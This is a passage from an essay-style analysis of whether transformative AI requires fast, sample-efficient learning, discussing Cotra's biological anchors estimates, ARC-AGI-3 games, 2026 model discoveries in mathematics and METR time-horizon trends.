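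A saved program can hold a skill as well as a fact. When ARC Prize let Astra write and run code, Astra built a set of tools for each game. In a maze with guards, it first wrote a program for finding its way, then added programs for combat and for predicting patrols. It also wrote one to compare its predictions with what happened. Another model could use such tools without learning the game again. Faisal reports that Alexis Fox and co-authors won the contest's paper prize for a related method that keeps a complete history of a game and lets the model search it with code.

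Written notes have their own weaknesses. The model has to find the right note when it needs it, the note takes up part of the model's input, and some skills are hard to put into words. A wrong note can also do lasting harm, as Opus 4.7's false theory about clicking did in the next level.

A developer can instead change the model's parameters. In test-time training, the developer briefly trains the model on the few solved examples that come with a puzzle, usually after creating more by rotating the grids or swapping the colours. This method reached 53.5 percent on the first ARC test in 2024, according to the *ARC-AGI-3* paper. A model can therefore also learn from a handful of examples by changing its parameters, but the change helps only with that one kind of puzzle.

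A developer can also have a model solve problems using its notes, then train it to give the same answers without them. Frieder recorded complete runs of the system so that the model could train on them in a similar way. One contest entry switched to parameters trained by reinforcement learning six hours into its run. That training could improve the model's general play, but the rules of each new game stayed in the files.

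Moving notes into a model's parameters is hard for the same reasons that facts are hard to learn in pretraining. The gain from each reading fades, and the model needs to see a fact in several wordings before it can use it. The model could write those wordings itself, but this takes more computation. Storing everything in the parameters may not be desirable anyway, because a model often uses a fact more flexibly when the fact is in its input.

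ARC-AGI-3 tests memory only from one level of a game to the next. It does not test whether a model that has played fifty games learns the fifty-first any faster, or whether the notes it keeps in files would still be useful after months of work in one company. For tasks that long, good notes may be enough, or models may need to update their parameters as they work.

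## Whether transformative AI must learn as quickly as a person

A model that works in one company for months will meet problems its developers never prepared it for. The critic's fourth premise is that AI cannot transform the world unless it learns to handle such problems quickly, from little data. Cotra (2020) makes the fullest case for this premise in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*.

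### Cotra's reasoning

Cotra's tenfold rise in growth would take the world economy's normal growth rate from 3 percent a year to 30 percent, doubling the economy in under three years. Cotra saw two ways a single model could cause this.

AI could transform the economy in two ways. It could do most kinds of work, so that large parts of the economy could grow at the pace of AI workers, which think faster than people. Or it could speed up research on a technology that would itself transform the economy, such as building things atom by atom or running a copy of a human brain on a computer. That research would have to go much more than ten times faster, and Cotra pictured an automated scientist that could do the hardest parts of it.

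Both kinds of model would have to learn quickly about things their training had not fully covered. A substitute for almost any worker would have to pick up new skills on the job, as a new employee does. An automated scientist would have to make sense of a complex field with very little help, because human researchers could not keep up with the model.

Cotra doubted that the usual training algorithm could produce such learning directly. Developers train neural networks with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) or close relatives of it, which adjust every parameter a little after each batch of data:

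new parameters = old parameters − learning rate × gradient

The gradient lists how steeply the loss would rise as each parameter increases. The learning rate is a small number that sets the size of each step, and "stochastic" refers to the random choice of data.

OpenAI's program for the video game *Dota* practised for 7,000 years of game time, while professional players train for a few years. Cotra suggested that people learn faster because they can reason about what a piece of information should change. A person who hears that the office has moved can work out at once that the old parking permit is useless and the commute will be longer. SGD applies the same rule to every piece of text, whether a joke or a theorem. A step of SGD on a sentence about the office move mainly makes that sentence, and others like it, a little more probable.

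Researchers had used SGD for decades without making it dramatically more sample-efficient, so Cotra thought they were unlikely to write by hand an algorithm that learned as efficiently as people do. She thought meta-learning was more likely to produce one, with SGD slowly training a model that had its own, faster way of learning. Evolution seems to have done something similar over hundreds of millions of generations by producing brains that learn within a lifetime.

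### What became of the prediction about meta-learning

Cotra was right that slow training could produce a fast learner. In 2020 nobody had shown a model learning something that takes a person more than a few minutes to learn, such as a new video game. Cotra estimated that training a model to learn new games as quickly as people do would take about 2 × 10^25 FLOP and cost $200 million, which Cotra thought explained why nobody had done it. By September 2026 GPT-6 Astra could work out the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 in fewer actions than the human baseline. Astra's estimated training compute was nearly 50 times Cotra's figure, but that training also produced all of Astra's other abilities.

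The evidence also mostly supports Cotra's low expectations of hand-written algorithms. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) describes a study by Jerry Han, a Princeton student, that compared text datasets and network designs from 2019 to 2026. Better datasets explained more of the progress in pretraining than better designs did, and the datasets had improved mainly through filtering and synthetic data. But network design is only one part of a learning method, and other changes to training have considerably reduced the amount of text needed in small experiments.

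The last steps of Cotra's argument have held up fairly well, but the earlier steps, where she argues that transformative work requires fast learning, are more doubtful.

### Work that developers can prepare a model for

A model does not have to learn a job quickly if its developer can teach it slowly beforehand. Patel concedes this in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, although the essay is mostly about how badly models learn. He imagines a person who has to read all the public code on GitHub to become a competent programmer. Nobody would pay to train such a person, because they could work on only one project at a time. A model that needs to read as much code can be well worth training, because the developer pays for the training once and every copy has the skill.

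Slow learning is a serious handicap mainly for rare skills, because the cost of teaching a model a common skill is spread over many people. Suppose, for illustration, that it costs $50 million to teach a model a skill and $20,000 to teach a person. The model is cheaper to teach once it replaces more than 2,500 newly trained people. If a million people need the skill, teaching the model costs $50 for each of them. If only ten people in one company need it, the cost is $5 million each, and the developer will not bother.

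In her report, Cotra accepted that models trained only on short tasks could probably automate more than 5 percent of paid work, or make it much more efficient. For customer service, a developer would pretrain a model on web text, fine-tune it on call transcripts, and let it answer live calls with a person ready to step in. The developer would then train it by reinforcement learning, using ratings from customers or supervisors as scores. Cotra's other candidates included booking appointments, writing routine code, and tying knots or folding things in factories. All of this work consists of short, fairly repetitive tasks.

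Automating common work would not be enough for tenfold growth, however. Suppose an economy needs every kind of work in fixed proportions, AI does a share s of it for free, and the people it displaces move to the work that remains. Output can then rise by a factor of

1 / (1 − s)

Automating 5 percent of work would raise output by about 5 percent, and automating half would double it, but each gain would happen only once. Ten years of growth at 30 percent a year would multiply output by almost 14, which by the same arithmetic would require AI to do about 93 percent of all work. This calculation is too strict, since a real economy would shift towards whatever AI made cheap, and discoveries could raise output in other ways. But it shows why Cotra asked for AI that could replace almost any worker. If a fifth of work depends on things nobody can train a model for in advance, that fifth could limit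 how much automating the rest would raise output.

### How much of a job is unforeseen

Patel regards this as a question more about jobs than about AI. Some jobs are predictable, while others involve daily problems quite unlike anything in the training data. He puts software engineering in the second group. In June 2026 he said he would bet that demand for human software engineers would be higher in 2028 than at the time he spoke.

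The outcome of the bet would be weak evidence about how well models handle unfamiliar problems. AI could make software so cheap that companies order far more of it and hire more engineers, even if models handle most of those problems. Demand for engineers could also fall because of a recession.

An employer could test this more directly by recording every task given to a new employee for six months, along with the documents and corrections the employee receives. A model trained before the six months began would do the same tasks in the same order twice, once starting each task afresh and once keeping notes on everything that had happened so far. Tasks the model completes only with notes depend on local knowledge that notes can record. If the employee improves steadily and the model with notes does not, the job needs a kind of learning that the model lacks.

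People who use models every day disagree about how such a test would come out. Patel has described writing essays with a model whose suggestions were bad for the first few paragraphs but became good once he had rewritten enough of its text. The model lost what it had learned about his style when the session ended. In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz answers that Patel could collect examples of his rewriting and put them into the model's input at the start.

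This is a good answer where a few pages can show what the user wants. It works less well for another of Patel's examples, in which software condenses the record of a session and the coding model then often undoes an improvement it worked out with him earlier. To prevent that, the model or the user has to know in advance which details will matter, whereas an experienced employee seldom has to decide what to remember about a project.

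### Discoveries made by models in 2026

In 2026, models trained in the usual way, on very large amounts of data, made many discoveries in mathematics and theoretical computer science, even though research had seemed most likely to require fast learning.

One of them concerns a logic problem called 3-SAT. The input is a list of conditions on true-or false variables, each with up to three ways to satisfy it, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". The problem is to decide whether some setting of the variables satisfies all the conditions. With n variables there are 2^n settings, so trying them all for 100 variables takes about 10^30 attempts. Faster methods existed, but under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the time any method needs must still grow exponentially with n.

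OpenAI announced on 26 October 2026 that its model had refuted the hypothesis. The next day Anthropic published its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026). An internal Claude model had found the core algorithm on 16 October without human input, and researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation. The algorithm also counts the settings that satisfy the conditions, which is a harder problem.

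Claude wrote 14 million tokens to find the algorithm. That is about 10 million words, or a twentieth of the language a person encounters by adulthood. None of this text was new data from the outside world. Claude had learned the background in training and worked out the rest through further computation.

The discovery changes what theorists know about hard problems, but it has no practical use so far. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm just tries every setting unless the input has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

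A month later, on 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had discovered a proof of the Riemann hypothesis "working with Claude", in a statement quoted in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (Yates, 2026). The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns a function closely connected with how prime numbers are spread out. If it is true, the places where the function equals zero all lie on a single line, apart from some that are easy to find.

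Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it a day later. Dozens of people had compiled the code, and two separate tools confirmed that it proved the standard statement of the hypothesis. Several independent programs then checked the proof itself, including two that have been formally proved never to accept a false argument. Anthropic has since used Claude to cut the proof to 76,000 lines, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #196* (2026).

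This proof is weaker evidence of what a model can do alone. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search, starting from a simpler mathematical setting, and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. In *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026), Anthropic described an earlier attempt in which a research version of Claude failed to prove the hypothesis but improved the known lower bound on the fraction of zeros that obey it.

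These were two results among hundreds. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* covers topics from sphere packing in many dimensions to group theory and quantum games. In September, OpenAI's model also solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for moving fluids, and in October the company released 706 results at once. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, notes that expert forecasters had given a 10 percent chance that AI or anyone else would solve another Millennium Prize Problem by the end of the year. The Riemann hypothesis was one of those problems.

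A learner can therefore make important discoveries even if it needed tens of thousands of times as much text as a person to get started. Wide reading seems to make up for slow learning. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, attributes the models' success to great persistence and a superhuman ability to connect ideas from neighbouring fields. Anthropic's paper on 3-SAT cites 92 works, some of them on octonions, an eight-dimensional number system with no obvious link to logic problems. Few people who study 3-SAT would also have learned about octonions, so a model's training text may cover parts of a problem that looks new to a specialist.

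The discoveries show that a model can do research without learning from scratch as efficiently as a child. They don't show that research requires no fast learning. In a long proof, a model has to build on results it worked out only hours before. It can do so because they are still in its input or its notes, and using them this way is a form of fast learning.

### Whether mathematics is typical of research

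Mathematics suits today's models unusually well. It has a large literature, most of it written out in full, and a computer can check a finished proof. A failed attempt uses up only computation, so a model can make thousands and keep the one that works. Developers can also use these checks to score attempts in reinforcement learning.

Even within mathematics, models have done best where checking is easiest. Patel quotes Toby Ord, who sees "very little evidence that they can ask powerful questions" or open up new fields. Patel replies that models solved a Millennium Prize Problem without that ability. His reply is fair for solving set problems, but an automated scientist would also have to choose problems. It can take a century to find out whether a new concept was a good one, which is too long for a developer to wait to score an attempt. Patel discussed this delay in an interview with Grant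 Sanderson, who makes popular videos about mathematics.

In other sciences the data itself is scarce. Suppose a laboratory can run 50 experiments a year on some disease. A learner that needs 1,000 results to find the pattern would take 20 years, while one that needs 20 results would take about five months. A hundred laboratories working in parallel could cut the 20 years to about ten weeks, at a hundred times the yearly cost, but only if no experiment depends on the result of another. When each experiment has to build on the last, more laboratories hardly help, and sample efficiency determines how fast the research can go.

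Reasoning can reduce the number of experiments needed, though. If a scientist has 1,000 possible explanations and each experiment rules out half of those that remain, ten experiments are enough. Choosing such experiments takes knowledge and thought, which models have in abundance, and the best models already do something similar in the ARC-AGI-3 games. Real experiments are noisier than those games, and the right explanation may not be among those the scientist considered. Still, a model could learn quickly from scarce data by reasoning about it, even if learning the same thing through training would take thousands of examples.

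Mathematics is thus a poor guide to the research on Cotra's list. Atom-by-atom manufacturing and copying a brain would both require many physical measurements that nobody has made. AI research falls between mathematics and these projects. Its experiments can be expensive, but they run on computers and produce a number, such as the loss on text the model hasn't seen. For that reason, mathematical discoveries have persuaded some people that models will soon automate AI research, but the same discoveries are weak evidence about what models will do in medicine or engineering.

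Williams raises the possibility that this kind of ability does not extend far beyond mathematics and code, so that models could solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. Planning a wedding doesn't require exceptional intelligence, but it does require finding out what a particular family wants, which records of past weddings don't contain.

### Who still thinks fast learning is required

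Early in 2026 Patel thought that superintelligence, meaning AI better than the best people in every field, was probably most of a decade away. By November he expected it by 2030. He still thinks that missing learning abilities limit what models can do at work, and that models remain worse than people at almost everything. He says, for example, that GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize Problem but can't work as his video editor. He estimates that information technology is about 1 percent of the economy, and that the well-defined coding tasks models do best are a small part of that.

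Patel now thinks that AI research is one of the few things models can master without learning as people do, and that models will then work out how to add the abilities they lack. On this view, an AI must learn quickly to be able to do every job, but an AI that learns slowly could invent it. The fourth premise could then be true without being a reason to think transformative AI is far off.

Lambert (2026), who writes about how language models are built, agrees with part of this in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*. He expects models to become superhuman within a few years at the engineering needed to run large numbers of chips together. That would make experiments much easier, but he doubts it would make the models "dramatically different in nature". The disagreement is about whether faster engineering leads to new ideas about learning.

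Byrnes goes further than Patel and asks for an AGI that keeps changing its parameters as it works, while Sutskever considers poor generalisation the main problem with models. But both are mainly discussing AI with human-like abilities, and an AI could speed up growth without having all of those abilities.

Others accept that models learn inefficiently but deny that it matters much. O'Neill argues in *I agree with Dwarkesh that the million-fold sample efficiency gap is real* that the comparison measures "the wrong loop", namely the wasteful process that produces a model. AI companies also seem to be betting that they can make a lot of progress without human-like learning. Patel says they plan to train models directly for common office work, automate AI research, and leave the problem of sample efficiency to the automated researchers.

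Forecasters who take all this seriously still disagree widely about timing. In a November 2026 conversation introduced by Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Daniel Kokotajlo gave a more than 50 percent chance that AI would be more competent than any human expert before 2029. Ege Erdil, one of the researchers who refitted the Chinchilla law, put the chance at about 20 percent. Erdil expects AI to be able to beat any game sold on Steam, a large online store, by 2027, but his median date for full automation is 2040, more than a decade later.

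## The alternative of a much larger training budget

Even if AI has to do work that nobody can prepare it for, a developer with enough compute could let a slow learner practise long tasks an enormous number of times. The critic's fifth premise is that training budgets this large are far in the future. Cotra's estimates of the compute required run from about 10^31 to 10^38 FLOP. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train, and the highest estimate for any model trained by December 2026 is about 10^27.

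### What training on long tasks would cost

Cotra's report estimates the cost as

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^0.8

F is the computation the model does in one subjective second, the time it needs to process as much data as a person takes in during a second. For a language model, that is three or four words, according to Epoch AI's summary of the report. H is the effective horizon length, which is how much experience, in subjective seconds, it takes to tell whether a small change to the model helped. P is the number of parameters. Training requires K × P^0.8 samples of experience, each of length H, where K is about 1,700.

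Cotra took F from the brain, which she put at about 10^15 operations a second. She raised this to 10^16 because engineers' networks would probably be less efficient. Neural networks in 2020 did very roughly 30 operations per parameter per second, which gives P = 3 × 10^14. Cotra described this as slightly below the number of synapses in the human brain, which she put at 10^14 to 10^15. The number of stretches is then

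1,700 × (3 × 10^14)^0.8 ≈ 6.5 × 10^14

or about two per parameter. The table multiplies this by F and by three possible values of H.

| Effective horizon | Total experience | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 21 million years | 6 × 10^30 FLOP |
| 1 hour | 74 billion years | 2 × 10^34 FLOP |
| 1 year | 650 trillion years | 2 × 10^38 FLOP |

In the March 2021 thread, the writer who followed up estimated that transformative AI would need "10^30+ FLOP" if training on short tasks was not enough. By this formula, it needs about 10^30 FLOP even when short tasks *are* enough. If the horizon has to be an hour or a year, the plus sign stands for another four to eight powers of ten.

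Cotra was most uncertain about the horizon, and thought anything from a second to several years was plausible. She considered short horizons (up to 17 minutes), medium ones (up to about 12 days) and long ones (up to 32 years), with median training compute of about 10^31, 3 × 10^34 and 10^38 FLOP. Epoch AI reports that she gave them weights of 15, 30 and 20 percent, and divided the rest among other ways of estimating the compute needed. Epoch's summary gives 10^32 FLOP for short horizons and 10^37 for long ones, so a tenfold difference between these estimates means little.

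The formula also gives an estimate of how much more computation slow learning requires. By Cotra's figures, a brain does about 10^24 operations in its first 32 years. Even with a horizon of one second, training a transformative model would take more than six million times as many.

The 0.8 exponent came from evidence available in 2020, but the later Chinchilla rule of 20 tokens per parameter gives a similar result. Under that rule, a model with 3 × 10^14 parameters would train on 6 × 10^15 tokens, which would take about 10^31 FLOP. The short-horizon estimate has therefore held up well for the compute needed to train a brain-sized language model. The formula separately assumes that AI has to be that large to transform the economy.

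### The price of a model that learns video games

Cotra used the same formula to estimate the cost of a model that learns new video games as quickly as people do. Learning a game well takes a person hours, so she set the horizon at one hour. She guessed that the model had to be larger than a bee's brain but could be smaller than a mouse's, with at least 3 billion parameters and 10^11 operations per subjective second. That gives

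3,600 × 10^11 × 1,700 × (3 × 10^9)^0.8 ≈ 2 × 10^25 FLOP

(The printed calculation uses 10^11 as the number of parameters, which would give 4 × 10^26. Her stated result requires 3 billion parameters.) The training would consist of about 65 billion hour-long games, or more than 7 million years of play.

GPT-6 Astra can now learn short, unfamiliar games in fewer actions than a typical person, and it almost certainly did not get there by this route. If Astra uses a trillion parameters for each token, and the right horizon is 7.4 minutes, the length of the median human attempt at the ARC-AGI-3 games, then training it on games alone would take about 3 × 10^28 FLOP by the formula. That is about 30 times the estimated compute for everything Astra learned, including mathematics, programming and several languages. The multiple is rough because nobody outside OpenAI knows Astra's size. But Astra evidently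 gained the ability with much less compute than direct practice at that horizon would have required, presumably because most of what it takes to learn a game carries over from other training.

### Whether the horizon has to be long

Cotra expected long horizons mainly because natural selection had produced fast learning by testing brains over whole generations, each lasting months or years. A developer might have to watch two similar models for about as long to tell which one learned better on the job.

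Cotra also gave several reasons why the horizon could be shorter. People can judge an action by its likely results without waiting for them, as parents do when they praise a child for doing homework. A long decision may consist of short reasoning steps that a model can learn separately. Skill at short tasks may extend to longer ones, just as a model that has really learned how to add can add numbers of any length. The skills a model has to learn over long periods may also be simple. OpenAI's *Dota* program learned to play well with a horizon of about 2 minutes, although a game lasts about 20, because its excellent tactics made up for mediocre strategy.

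Training mixes experience of many lengths, so the average length depends on how much of it has to be long. If almost every stretch lasts a second, the average is barely above a second when one in a million lasts an hour, but nearly four days when one in a hundred has to last a year. Cotra illustrated this with a model in which a fraction q of the data goes to the shortest tasks, the same fraction of what remains goes to tasks ten times longer, and so on up to 32 years. Nobody knew the value of q for any important task, and lowering it from 0.8 to 0.2 raises the average horizon from 15 minutes to 4.4 years, which makes training 150,000 times as expensive.

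Developers have mostly pursued the cheap possibility, pretraining a model on text, where feedback comes at every token, and then training it on far fewer long tasks. *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, a 2021 paper, offered a way to estimate the saving. It measured how much pretraining on ordinary text helps a model that goes on to learn computer code:

D_T = 19,000 × D_F^0.18 × N^0.38

D_F is the amount of data on the new task, N is the number of parameters, and D_T is the amount of further data that the pretraining replaces.

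One reader of Cotra's report applied this law to a task whose horizon was 10 million times that of the pretraining, and which would otherwise need 10^13 examples. Because transfer improves with model size, the reader made the model 1,163 times as large and estimated that this would cut total compute roughly 16-fold, which is small compared with the factor of 10 million. The estimate was too high because it omitted that the larger model also needs 1,163 times as much compute to run on every long example. With this included, enlarging the model uses more compute than it saves, and pretraining a model of the original size saves only about 13 percent.

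The law is only weak evidence that cheap pretraining won't be enough to reach long tasks. Researchers fitted it to one pair of tasks, in models far smaller than a brain, and the reader extrapolated it over many powers of ten, with heavy caveats. Evidence from the games, which comes from existing models, points the other way.

*Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, a later paper by a researcher at Epoch AI, finds some theoretical support for the underlying idea that the compute needed to learn a task grows in proportion to its horizon. In reinforcement learning, for example, a longer delay before the reward makes each estimate of how to change the model noisier, so training needs proportionally more attempts. But experiments, even those run by leading laboratories, give widely different estimates of how data requirements grow with model size, and measuring the horizon of a real task would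 be harder still. Running a company has feedback loops that last for years, but someone learning to run one also gets useful feedback every day, and nobody knows how to divide the job into its shorter parts.

The researcher concludes that horizon length is too hard to measure to be useful in forecasting training compute, but describes this conclusion as weak. In the discussion below the essay, the researcher recommends keeping Cotra's broad spread of horizons and perhaps leaning towards the shorter ones, because people have so often turned long problems into short ones. This seems right, and it leaves the critic with much less reason for confidence, because "far in the future" depends on a number that could be off by a factor of a hundred thousand.

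### How fast training budgets grew

Cotra's forecast put transformative AI at around 2050. It depended on the cost of training and how quickly developers would become able to pay it. She combined spending, the price of compute and algorithmic progress, which lets developers reach the same performance with less compute. Effective compute is actual compute multiplied by the gains from algorithmic progress, so it can be compared with a requirement that assumes 2020 methods.

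Cotra's forecast implied that effective compute would grow by a factor of about 3.6 a year. Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) reports that it grew by a factor of about 10.7, using Epoch AI's figures from a review by John Crox. Actual compute grew by a factor of 3.6 a year, somewhat faster than Cotra expected, and algorithms became about 3.0 times as efficient each year, compared with the 1.3 times she expected.

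Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on a study of image recognition. Between 2012 and 2019, the compute needed to match AlexNet, an early program, fell 44-fold, halving every 16 months. She then lowered the rate because she expected slower progress on a task that nobody could yet optimise for directly. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching AlexNet had become easy. She had warned that she spent less time on this estimate than on any other main part of the forecast.

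The growth of the largest known training runs matches the figure for actual compute. Our World in Data's highest estimate is 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP, for GPT-6 Astra. That is about 3,000 times the compute used to train GPT-3 a little more than six years earlier, or growth of 3.6 times a year.

If algorithms also improved threefold every year, they made that compute about 1,000 times as effective, which gives Astra an effective 10^30 FLOP. The thread's writer thought 10^30 was plausible by 2041 but probably not by 2031. Astra's developers actually used only about a thousandth as many operations. The next table extends both trends from September 2026.

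| Compute needed | What it would pay for | Actual compute, growing 3.6 times a year | Effective compute, growing 10.7 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^30 FLOP | The thread's lower figure | 2032 | 2026 |
| 6 × 10^30 | One-second horizon | 2033 | 2027 |
| 2 × 10^34 | One-hour horizon | 2040 | 2031 |
| 2 × 10^38 | One-year horizon | 2047 | 2035 |

The right-hand column is the fairer comparison with Cotra's requirements, but it multiplies compute by an uncertain estimate of algorithmic progress. Andrej Karpathy calculated that the cost of training GPT-2 fell 600-fold over seven years, or 2.5-fold a year, and part of that fall came from cheaper chips. Measuring progress on a target as easy as GPT-2 may understate progress at the frontier, but if algorithms had improved only twofold a year, Astra's effective compute would be below 10^29. Better training text also accounts for some of the measured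 progress. Researchers measure these gains mostly on short tasks such as predicting text, so the gains may not carry over to learning from tasks that last a year.

Money limits the growth in actual compute. Cotra assumed that a dollar bought at most about 10^17 operations in 2020, and she expected the price to halve every two and a half years. On that trend, 6 × 10^30 operations would cost about $11 trillion in 2026, more than a third of annual US output. She did not expect anyone to spend more than 1 percent of a country's annual output on one training run. For the United States, that is about $300 billion, which would buy less than 2 × 10^29 operations. Developers cannot keep multiplying their spending until 2040, so better methods have to close much of the gap between the compute they can afford and what long-horizon training requires.

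With growth this fast, the choice of horizon also affects the forecast date less than one might expect. Going from an hour to a year multiplies the compute needed by nearly 9,000, but effective compute growing 10.7 times a year grows by more than that in four years. Alexander reports that Cotra's forecast barely changes using only the estimate for a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days. Correcting the growth rates matters much more. When Crox put Epoch AI's figures into Tom Davidson's updated version of Cotra's model, the date for AGI moved from 2043 to 2030.

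Growth may have sped up again since then. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) discusses an investigation of Anthropic by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, where she now works. She infers from the public version of METR's report that AI has already made overall progress at Anthropic twice as fast as its best sustained rate before AI contributed much. If this speedup spreads to other companies and lasts, the right-hand dates in the table are too late.

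### Whether there is enough text

A larger training budget would also require more data. At three or four words per subjective second, the one-second horizon requires roughly 3,000 trillion tokens, about 90 times as many as DeepSeek-V4-Pro processed. A one-hour horizon requires 3,600 times as many again, far more than any collection of human writing contains.

The supply of text does not yet limit the largest runs. By the Chinchilla rule, the best use of Astra's compute would be to train a model with about 2.8 trillion parameters on 56 trillion tokens, an amount of text within the range developers report using. For a run of 10^30 actual operations, the rule gives about 1,800 trillion tokens. As long as compute grows by a factor of 3.6 a year, the ideal amount of text nearly doubles each year, while web text grows by only 3 percent. Unless the text-saving methods that work in small experiments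 also work at this scale, the supply of human writing is likely to limit ordinary pretraining well before it reaches Cotra's requirements.

Long-horizon training would not rely on human writing, however. Cotra imagined many copies of a model competing and cooperating in simulated worlds for years of subjective time, or spending a simulated year on a theorem before a person judged the result. *Fermi estimate of future training runs*, an older calculation on Gwern Branwen's website, estimates that a brain-sized model would need between 10^12 and 10^26 examples. It suggests that simulation could supply them at little extra cost, or that play among several models could do so at a higher cost. Models that practise on mathematics or code already generate their own examples, which a computer can check. In such fields, more compute can make up for a shortage of text, and this route already assumes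 that more compute is available.

The same approach fails when results have to come from real events. Developers can run a simulated year in an afternoon, but they cannot speed up a clinical trial or the first year of a company. GPT-3's training took about 100,000 rounds of adjustment, each of which depended on the one before. If every round had to wait for the outcome of a real one-year project, training would take 100,000 years, no matter how many projects ran at once. Cotra therefore assumed that a long-horizon model could get only a tiny share of its data from real people. Without fast learning, this kind of work requires a good simulation or a good short-term substitute for the result, and a larger budget can pay for those only if somebody knows how to make them.

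### How long a task models can now do

Cotra's effective horizon describes how a model learns, while METR's similarly named time horizon describes what a trained model can do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the time horizon as the task length, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which a model succeeds half the time. A model trained almost entirely on short tasks could have a long time horizon, which would be evidence that long tasks do not require long-horizon training.

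Alexander blurs this difference when he argues that METR's results rule out Cotra's shortest horizon, because models can already do tasks that take people seconds and AGI has not arrived. Her short-horizon estimate was for a model trained with about 10^31 FLOP, and no such model exists yet.

To measure the time horizon, METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. A model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to its successes:

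chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's time horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Each task has to be a single piece of work, such as debugging a system in which each repair reveals a new fault. A thousand separate one-hour problems count as one-hour tasks.

From 2019 to 2025, the longest time horizon of any model doubled about every seven months. At the start of 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest, at about five hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) says she predicted in January that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, and gave only a one-in-five chance that it would exceed about 40 hours. By early March, METR had estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and she already thought her forecast was much too cautious.

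METR's update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. That is about tenfold growth a year. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, had found the same rate. It predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of companies' compute, but growth has not slowed so far.

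The exact lengths are much less certain than the trend. METR's range for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR (2026) acknowledges that, in the version of the test it introduced in January, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours and estimated the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for errors in the human times changes the doubling time by less than 10 percent, but that a consistent mistake in those times could shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3. Increasing the horizon by the same multiple is also not always equally hard. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that difficulty for models hardly changes between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes, so the tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than the one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

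A model with a time horizon of a week cannot necessarily do a week of somebody's job. METR compares models with a newly hired contractor who knows nothing about the project, and most of its tasks have a result that a program can check. Time horizons are shorter on ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's trend with data that OpenAI and Google published about their own research tasks. At 80 percent reliability, the extrapolated time horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI observed and 41 times as long as Google observed. Part of the difference comes from using extrapolations instead of METR's own measurements.

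Models did worst on tasks where success depends on judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in one of METR's new tasks, models had to design tests of AI for METR's researchers, who found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Such work is hard to score, which makes it hard to teach by reinforcement learning.

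In 2021, the critic placed both medium- and long-horizon tasks in the distant future. A work week falls within Cotra's medium range, so for software with checkable results, the ability to do medium tasks arrived in under six years. It also took far less compute than her formula gives. Astra's actual compute is about a 25-millionth of the formula's figure for a brain-sized model with a one-hour horizon, and its effective compute is about a 25,000th. Either the useful horizon was much shorter than the tasks or a much smaller model was enough, and probably both are true.

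AI models cannot yet complete projects that take months. At the current rate, METR's time horizon would reach a month of working hours around the middle of 2027, rather than in 2030 as its original trend suggested. But METR warns against reading much into horizons of months or years. Most projects of that length involve other people, and when METR gave this warning, none of its tasks required a model to work with anyone. A model could therefore reach a one-month horizon on self-contained programming tasks without being tested on whether it can spend a month learning what a particular company needs.

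## Whether a more efficient learning algorithm will be found

A model that could learn how a company does things from a month of ordinary work would not need a vast training budget. In the March 2021 thread, the writer who followed up on Byrnes's reply doubted that anyone would soon discover how to build one, and asked why sample efficiency should improve dramatically now if it had improved only slowly in the past.

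The writer was not sure that past progress had been slow, and it wasn't slow in Atari games, where Dorner estimates that sample efficiency doubled every 10 to 18 months. At that pace, the roughly hundredfold gap that remains in language would close in five and a half to ten years. But nobody has measured such a trend for language models, and progress in games may be a poor guide to progress in text.

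Byrnes gave four reasons for optimism. Transformers improved on what came before them, so something will probably improve on transformers. Many researchers were working on sample efficiency. Sample-efficient algorithms already existed, though nobody had developed them as far as transformers or run them at the same scale. And sample efficiency might not matter much, because there was plenty of text to predict.

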